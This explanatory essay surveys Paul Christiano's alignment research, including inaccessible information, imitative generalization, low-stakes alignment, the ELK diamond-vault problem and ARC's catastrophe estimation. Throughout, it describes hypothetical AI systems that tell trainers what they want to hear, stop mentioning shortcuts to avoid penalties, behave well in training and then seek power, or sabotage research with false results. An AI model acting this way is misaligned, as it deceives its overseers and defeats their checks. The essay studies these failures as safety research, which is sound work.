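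The guarantee holds on average, not in every debate. The proof shows only that a suitable estimator exists, because its procedure for constructing one needs the true answers. Three of the authors found and corrected an error in the main theorem of an early version. Barnes, commenting on *Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), a shorter account by Brown-Cohen and Irving, admired the formal work but did not think it should much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. The assumption that the AI can answer every subquestion excludes a case that had worried Barnes and Christiano, in which an expert knows something from long experience but has no manageable argument that a layperson could follow.

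### What Alice says and what she thinks

Christiano had described that kind of knowledge earlier in 2020, in *Inaccessible information*. He imagined a model trained to predict what Alice will say next. People can score its predictions by waiting for her to speak. To predict well, the model may build a detailed picture of what Alice is thinking, but nobody can directly check a report about her thoughts.

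He counted information as accessible if people can check it directly, perhaps with the help of other accessible information. He also counted it as accessible if they can get it by transfer, which happens when the simplest model that answers the checkable questions correctly also answers others correctly. A model that predicts tomorrow by simulating physics might also predict next year, though Christiano did not know whether long-range forecasts would really transfer. He doubted that Alice's thoughts would, because the model would need extra machinery to put its internal picture of them into words. It may also be much harder to establish how much money is really in a bank account than to check what the statement shows.

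He gave a second illustration in *"Unsupervised" translation as an (intent) alignment problem* (2020). Suppose a language model trains on plenty of English and Klingon, with no matching texts and no bilingual speakers. It becomes fluent in both, so in some sense it has learned enough to explain a Klingon sentence in English. But nobody can score its translations, and rewarding it for plausible ones would encourage sensible English whether or not it matched the meaning of the Klingon.

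The obvious remedy is to reward the model for correct answers where people can check them, and for plausible and consistent answers elsewhere. Christiano compared two policies that this training might produce. An honest policy describes Alice as the model represents her. An instrumental policy gives whichever answer it predicts the trainer will score highest. If the question is whether Alice is happy, it gives the answer it predicts the questioner will find most believable.

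Where people can check the answer, the true one scores best, so the honest reporter and the instrumental policy both give it. Elsewhere the instrumental policy scores at least as well, and it scores better whenever the truth looks wrong to people. This holds only once the model understands its trainers well, since a weak model would often misjudge what they wanted to hear. The instrumental policy may also be simpler to learn. People can observe the trainer's score, so a model that is good at predicting observable things can already predict it. The instrumental policy only has to replace the original question with one about that score, while the honest reporter needs a way to put Alice's thoughts into words.

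Christiano called the argument informal and saw possible ways around it, but he had no finished method for any of them. The instrumental policy has to work out what is true and then what to say, so honest reporting should take a little less computation. Earlier versions of a model might help check later ones, or researchers might learn enough about how a model works internally to tell the two policies apart.

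A similar difficulty arises in a simpler, hypothetical case where developers penalise a model whenever its written reasoning mentions taking a shortcut. The model could avoid the penalty by giving up shortcuts or by no longer mentioning them, and its score would be the same either way. Developers might still catch the unmentioned shortcuts by inspecting the work, but the instrumental policy matters most where nobody can check.

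### When hidden knowledge becomes dangerous

Christiano thought that inaccessible information would become a safety problem if people cared about inaccessible facts, AI systems that used such facts had a competitive advantage, and some systems could use them to gain influence for their own goals.

He expected all three to hold. People want others to be well, and would not be satisfied with smiling faces on a camera. To show the competitive advantage, he imagined a company that made every decision by testing which option improved some easily measured number. It would use up everything it could not measure, such as the quality of its code and the goodwill of its customers. A model that learns to predict its total reward over the next 50 minutes might extend that idea to the next 50 years. An AI can pursue human flourishing only if that particular quantity is accessible, but it could become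 dangerous by pursuing almost any accessible long-term goal. People would then be unable to match its strategies, and the strategy-stealing assumption would fail.

He concluded that amplification and debate were unlikely to be enough on their own, because eventually a model would have knowledge that the amplified overseer never produced. He still considered amplification by far the best concrete strategy to scale up. When a reader asked whether he had become more pessimistic about it, he said he was trying to identify its hardest cases, which he suspected would be hard for other approaches too.

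Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of alignment, doubted that gaining access to the information would solve the problem. An AI that wants paperclips can reason directly about how to make them, while an amplified overseer has to reason through what a person would conclude, and so performs worse. Kosoy thought a trade-off between safety and performance was probably unavoidable, and preferred to use the first aligned superhuman systems to build defences before unaligned ones arrived. Alex Flint, another alignment researcher, read the essay as a general argument against developing AI by searching for whatever produces good outputs. Flint wanted people to understand how the system works instead. Christiano had listed some understanding of this kind among his possible remedies, but he was still looking for a method that would keep up with ordinary machine learning.

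### Borrowing people's assumptions

A month later he thought he might have found one. *Better priors as a safety problem* and *Learning the prior* (both 2020) trace the difficulty to a network's prior, its tendency to favour some explanations over others before it has seen any data. Any sufficiently broad prior leads to the same conclusions given enough data, but when data is limited, a network's behaviour in unfamiliar cases depends heavily on its prior, which is not much like a person's.

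Christiano also worried that training might find a goal-directed program inside the network that used a better prior than the network itself. For instance, the program could ignore every possible world in which it would not exist. It might predict well while people checked its predictions, then do something catastrophic. He wanted to give the whole system a good prior from the start, so that no program inside it would have this advantage.

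Let D be a set of examples, each a question x with a known answer y, and let D* be a set of new questions that may differ from those in D. The method looks for the set of background assumptions Z that maximises

log Prior(Z) + Σ log f(y | x, Z)

Prior(Z) is how probable people consider Z before they see the data. The model f learns to imitate people's judgements, and f(y | x, Z) is the probability that a person who accepted Z would give to the answer y. Σ adds up the terms for every example in D. Taking logarithms means that probabilities are added instead of multiplied, and totals closer to zero are better. Nobody has to read all of D, because each judgement is about Z alone or about one example.

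Barnes explained the method with photographs of dogs. All the huskies in D are on snow, but some of those in D* are on grass. The numbers in this table are invented.

| Assumption Z | log Prior(Z) | Fit to the data | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Huskies are known by their coats | −5 | −100 | −105 |
| Huskies are known by snow in the picture | −15 | −95 | −110 |

The first assumption wins because people find it much more plausible, even though it fits the data less well. A method based only on fit would choose snow and misidentify the huskies on grass. People who accept the winning Z then label a random sample of pictures from D*, and a network trained to imitate their labels handles the rest. The network only has to deal with pictures like those in its training sample, because people have already used what was learned from D to label pictures from D*. This is why Barnes and Christiano later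 called the method imitative generalization.

A Z of a few pages would limit the system to roughly human performance, so Christiano imagined one as large as a library, or far larger. A second model would represent it, and people would consult it through amplification or debate. They would then be back to judging something too big to read. If a thousand independent statements are each 99 per cent likely, the chance that all of them are true is about 1 in 23,000. Real statements depend on one another, and *Notes on Learning the Prior* (2022) uses a four-sided die to show why checking them in small groups can mislead. The claims "1 or 2", "1 or 3" and "1 or 4" are all true together a quarter of the time, and so is any pair of them. If the last claim is changed to "2 or 3", any pair is still true together a quarter of the time, but the three can never all be true.

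In January 2021 Christiano said he had moved away from very large versions of Z, partly because of obfuscated arguments. He now thought Z would have to reflect "something more like the structure of the unaligned neural network", and for the time being he considered only cases where people had time to study all of it. Irving later suggested that Z would probably end up as the network's weights, the adjustable numbers that training sets. Barnes had proposed a version in which Z is a network with written labels on its parts, so a person could reject the label "husky detector" on a part that responds only to snow. But if Z is a network, people would have to understand its inside well enough to extract what it knows, which is close to the original problem.

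Even a good Z would not guarantee good behaviour. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, pointed out that a network with an incentive to generalise as people do might still pursue power and imitate people only while that was useful. Another reader imagined a model that trains on N answers and then handles 10N more questions. If each answer has a 1 in 10N chance of being catastrophic, the problem will probably go unnoticed in training, but the model should still cause about one catastrophe in use. Christiano agreed that the method controlled only average quality and that rare failures needed separate treatment, but replied that without the method people would not even know which behaviour was good. In November 2021 he wrote that imitative generalization did not cover every case, at least without a great deal of further work, and that he was now concentrating on the hardest cases, which became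 the problem of eliciting latent knowledge.

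## What is low-stakes alignment, and why did he start there?

In April 2021, Christiano began working full-time on the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a new non-profit for research on intent alignment, as he wrote in *Announcing the alignment research center* (2021). A few days later, in an online question-and-answer session titled *AMA*, he explained that he had left OpenAI largely to return to conceptual and theoretical work. He would probably have left sooner if he had not ended up managing the alignment team after Geoffrey Irving's departure. Many of the colleagues he talked to were leaving too. He still valued applied work, and had stayed at OpenAI largely to get a team going that applied the best known methods to the newest models. He thought that even if alignment turned out not to be very hard, people might fail at it by doing a poor job in the final rush.

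In early 2022, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) had two researchers, Christiano and Mark Xu. According to *ARC is hiring!*, they wanted strategies that would keep working no matter how far developers scaled up machine learning or how the resulting models worked internally.

### Proposing and breaking

*My research methodology* (2021) describes how Christiano looked for such strategies. He wanted to rule out egregious misalignment, in which an AI strategically deceives people and resists their attempts to correct it. Whether a method prevents this usually depends on what networks learn. Nobody knows that for future models, so he planned for the worst case. He would propose a training algorithm and try to tell a plausible story in which it produced an egregiously misaligned or uncompetitive system. If he succeeded, he changed the algorithm and started again. One story is enough to reject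 an algorithm, and thinking of one is often quicker than testing the algorithm in practice.

In one of the stranger stories, which he used to test imitative generalization, Christiano imagined an AI that models the world atom by atom. It could predict a video perfectly without representing which atoms make up a person. Adding that information would make the model less probable without improving its predictions, so the search would leave it out, and people could not use the model to answer questions they cared about. Christiano then noticed that the story was impossible, because a computer can't simulate in full detail a world that contains it. But a model only somewhat more low-level than people's own would cause the same problem, so he kept the revised story and went back to work on the algorithm.

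He guessed that there was a 25 to 50 per cent chance of finding a strategy for which nobody could tell a plausible failure story. Most people around him thought success was unlikely. His optimism came partly from theoretical computer science, where researchers surprisingly often either solve a problem or learn why they can't. He also thought there was about an even chance that no big theoretical insight was coming and only experiments would matter, so he wanted theoretical and experimental work to go on at the same time.

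A reader objected that anyone can always tell a failure story. Nobody can foresee every situation, so the AI could always have learned a rule that worked in training and fails somewhere new. Christiano replied that this was only where he would begin. The story has to end with something bad happening, and he would need to explain what kind of model training produced, why training would favour it over a harmless one, and why it kills people instead of just making a mistake. He would add details until the story contradicted itself or something he knew, or until he was convinced that the remaining details could be filled in.

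Christiano admitted that deciding when to stop takes judgement. The reader accepted this but didn't feel able to apply the method. This limits the method, because an algorithm that passes has been tested only against the stories a few people managed to think of. Christiano compared his method to early cryptography, when researchers did not yet have exact definitions of security and told stories about how someone might learn a secret. Another reader thought the history of cryptography was a reason for pessimism. Christiano answered that theorists can usually describe the weaknesses of a real system in advance, and that people mostly don't care enough to fix them.

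### A world in which no single decision matters much

The problem of finding "a good objective" was too vague for this method, so Christiano replaced it with a more precise one. He called a situation low-stakes if no small number of decisions matters much. Only the system's average behaviour matters, measured over a period much longer than developers need to collect new data and retrain it. When conditions change, the AI may behave badly for a while, but its mistakes do little harm before developers train it on the new cases and it adapts. Developers therefore don't have to anticipate dangerous situations, and their main remaining task is to find an objective that rewards the right behaviour.

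In the formal version, an AI receives a series of T inputs and gives outputs y[1], y[2], … y[T]. Three quantities describe the stakes:

- U[t](y) is how well things can be expected to turn out if the AI gives output y at step t and then behaves as an aligned AI would at every later step.
- ρ is the largest difference that the choice of a single output can make to U[t].
- k is the retraining delay. When the AI acts at step t + k, developers have trained it on everything up to step t.

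Let y*[t] be the output of an aligned model that is as capable as the real one at step t. The total shortfall, compared with an AI that was aligned throughout, is

Σ (U[t](y*[t]) − U[t](y[t]))

where Σ adds up the terms for every step. The losses add up in this way because U[t] assumes aligned behaviour after step t, so the value that remains after one output is the starting value for the next. Suppose a fully aligned AI would achieve 100. The first output lowers this to 99, the second leaves it there, and the third lowers it to 98.5. The separate losses of 1, 0 and 0.5 add up to the full shortfall of 1.5.

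Online learning is the theory of systems that keep making decisions and learning from the results. A system's regret is how much worse it does in total than some good alternative. For certain problems without delay, ordinary training provably keeps regret to the order of ρ√T. Christiano's goal was a bound of order ρk√T that allowed for delay. Since √T grows more slowly than T, the average regret per decision shrinks as decisions accumulate. The table shows this for ρ = 1 and k = 30, ignoring constant factors.

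| Decisions (T) | Bound on total loss | Bound per decision |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 100 | 300 | 3 |
| 10,000 | 3,000 | 0.3 |
| 1,000,000 | 30,000 | 0.03 |

The first row's bound of 300 is not useful, because 100 decisions that can each lose at most 1 can lose at most 100 in total. With these numbers, the bound helps only after 900 decisions. It is also useless if a single decision can lose everything at stake, no matter how many decisions follow.

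### Where the argument could fail

The proof covers only convex losses, for which training can't get stuck at a solution that is better than those nearby but not the best overall. Neural networks do not have convex losses. Christiano replied that unaligned models are also held back when training misses the best solution, so it is enough to match the best model that training can find. Any satisfactory alignment scheme would also have to show that an aligned model is not much harder to find than an unaligned one, and he thought this was basically what the bound required. The experiments he knew of broadly supported his view. His reply is plausible, but it makes the guarantee depend on an aligned model being easy to find.

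The argument also assumes a perfect objective. Nobody can calculate U[t], because the best decision may depend on facts that people will not learn for years. Christiano expected to settle for an AI that does as well as an aligned one, judged by the best available estimate. Developers would still have to find an objective based on such estimates.

Finally, he assumed that no AI can quickly corrupt its training or seize resources from people. This excludes many catastrophes that worry researchers most, but Christiano thought plenty of danger remained. He imagined a world with so many safeguards that any big change would take tiny steps over thousands of days. If people couldn't understand the steps, things could still go badly wrong, much as in his story of gradual failure.

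Christiano preferred to focus on low-stakes alignment rather than "outer alignment" because the broader term made it easy to assume that a model with a good objective would generalise correctly. He considered generalising from checkable to uncheckable questions a central difficulty. He started with low stakes because he could define them, but he did not yet know how to state the problem of catastrophes precisely. He also thought that a good objective would probably require knowing what the model knows, which should also help against treacherous behaviour.

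### Rare catastrophes

Christiano had already written about the other half of the problem in 2018. A powerful system might do irreversible damage the first time it failed, so good average performance would not be enough. He considered three ways to improve worst-case performance. Developers could search for inputs that cause catastrophic behaviour and train the model on them, study how the model works inside, or prove mathematically that it stays within safe limits. The search can fail because a model might misbehave only in response to something its testers cannot produce. He hoped preventing catastrophes would be much easier than preventing every mistake.

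In another essay that year he asked whether the smallest circuit that solves a problem could contain an agent with goals of its own. Such an agent would have to work out which answer its trainers wanted and then decide to give it. A smaller circuit could keep the part that finds the answer and leave out the rest. Christiano suspected that the smallest circuits contain no such agents, but he had no proof. He did not think the question was very important in itself, because real training also favours programs that are simple to describe, which may not be the ones that compute least.

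### The diamond in the vault

The search for a good objective led him back to honest answers. In several essays from mid-2021, he proposed experiments to test whether a model trained on questions people can check would also answer other questions honestly, and he looked for training methods that would favour honesty over the instrumental policy. He also described a problem that arises when an AI's concepts differ from ours. To answer a question about a tree, such an AI has to translate between its concepts and ours, and the simplest way may be to predict what a camera would show and then what a person would conclude from the video. An answer reached this way will be wrong whenever the video is misleading.

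In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) developed this into a problem they called ELK. They imagined an AI that guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. One part of the AI, the predictor, forecasts what a camera will show after any series of actions, and the AI chooses actions whose forecasts look good to people. Some of those actions might let a thief take the diamond and leave a fake or a doctored picture. The predictor must represent the trick somewhere to forecast the camera's view correctly, so the aim is to train a second part, the reporter, to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there.

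As with the honest and instrumental policies, training on cases that people can check could produce either of two reporters. The direct translator translates the facts in the predictor's internal model into human terms. The human simulator predicts what a person would believe after watching the video. If a thief hides the theft well enough, the direct translator reports that the diamond is gone and the human simulator reports that it is safe.

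One proposed remedy is to penalise complicated reporters. This might favour the direct translator, which only has to locate human concepts within the predictor, over the human simulator, which needs a full model of how people understand the world. But the direct translator may become more complicated as the predictor grows, and the human simulator does not. If the predictor represents a room as atoms and fields, even counting the people in it could take a very long translation. With a large enough predictor, the penalty would therefore favour the human simulator. Christiano and colleagues had more hope for penalising computing time, because the direct translator can reuse work the predictor has already done, but found a possible counterexample to this too. Even perfectly trained AI assistants might not be able to teach people everything the predictor has learned, because training a network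 may be a more efficient way to acquire some kinds of knowledge than any process people can follow.

A solution to ELK could provide much of the objective that low-stakes alignment needs. People assisted by AI could use honest answers to plain questions to judge predicted futures, and developers could train a system on those judgements. That system might still behave well in training and seek power afterwards, although Christiano and colleagues thought the same techniques would help with this. Christiano gave perhaps a 50 per cent chance that a worst-case solution was possible, and a 25 per cent chance of major progress within a year.

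### Low stakes in practice

Researchers at Britain's AI Security Institute used the low-stakes assumption in a 2025 sketch of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe to use. They considered an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for instance by reporting false results. Developers would train the agent through debate to be honest, keep training it during use, and give it only work that could tolerate some errors. The work must tolerate errors because the rest of the argument aims to show that the agent is mostly honest, and in high-stakes work a single lie could still be disastrous.

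One reader of Christiano's essay has since argued that existing techniques are good enough to "declare victory" on low-stakes alignment, and that outer alignment is therefore mostly solved. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) offers some support for this. AI agents developed training methods against ten known problems, including deception and flattery. The agents' best methods significantly reduced all ten and outperformed methods from 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each. These methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger than the one the agents had trained.

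But Chen and colleagues chose problems that public benchmarks can measure, and contrasted them with ELK and with supervising AI on tasks that people struggle to judge. Christiano's low-stakes goal includes those harder cases, because it compares the AI with an equally capable aligned model whether or not people can tell the difference. Good behaviour on tasks people can check is therefore not enough to show that the goal has been met. Hubinger makes a similar distinction in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*. He considers most current language models pretty well aligned but remains very worried about future ones.

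The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has moved its research towards rare catastrophes. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, an ARC researcher's personal account, describes a plan to estimate how often a model would cause a catastrophe and then train the model until the estimate is acceptably low. Ordinary testing means running the model many times and assuming that untested inputs resemble the tested ones. ARC wants to work from the model's internal structure instead, so that it could detect a danger even if no test had triggered it.

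The account explains the difference with a problem from number theory. Each whole number up to 2^30, about a billion, scores +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number, and the task is to estimate the average score. Suppose someone checks 1,000 numbers and finds 520 pluses and 480 minuses. A sampler divides the surplus of 40 by 1,000 and estimates 0.04. ARC's kind of estimator starts from the assumption that pluses and minuses balance and that one number's score doesn't help predict another's. It therefore still treats the unchecked numbers as balanced, divides the 40 by about a billion, and gets almost exactly zero. If that assumption is wrong, ARC hopes to find a structural reason and build it into the estimate.

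ARC has an algorithm of this kind that beats sampling for one simple type of network, on average over possible weights. Trained networks are harder because training adds a lot of structure, and the researcher writes that ARC does not fully understand even one non-trivial example of how to use that structure. ARC also needs to define the behaviour it wants to reward. The researcher calls this the most neglected part of the agenda, although finding a good objective was the problem Christiano put first in 2021.

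Specialists still disagree about how hard the full problem is. In an August 2026 debate (gustaf, 2026, *Transcript*), Yudkowsky said that aligning superintelligence was probably beyond the reach of current human institutions, and Irving strongly disagreed. That November, according to Patel's summary of their interview, Christiano thought no single current approach had better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence. He expected better grading and repairs to faulty rewards to help for the next few generations of models. After that, the hope was that AI systems would find a solution themselves while progress was accelerating.

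That would leave little time to notice mistakes and retrain, and the low-stakes argument depends on having that time. Christiano also doubted that companies could safely slow down once they were in trouble, since a rival might steal their models or methods and race ahead. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Christiano wanted developers to stop improving their training algorithms until their security was better, which he thought would take at least some months and possibly six to twelve. Christiano sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board and its safety committee, but said he was speaking as a private citizen.
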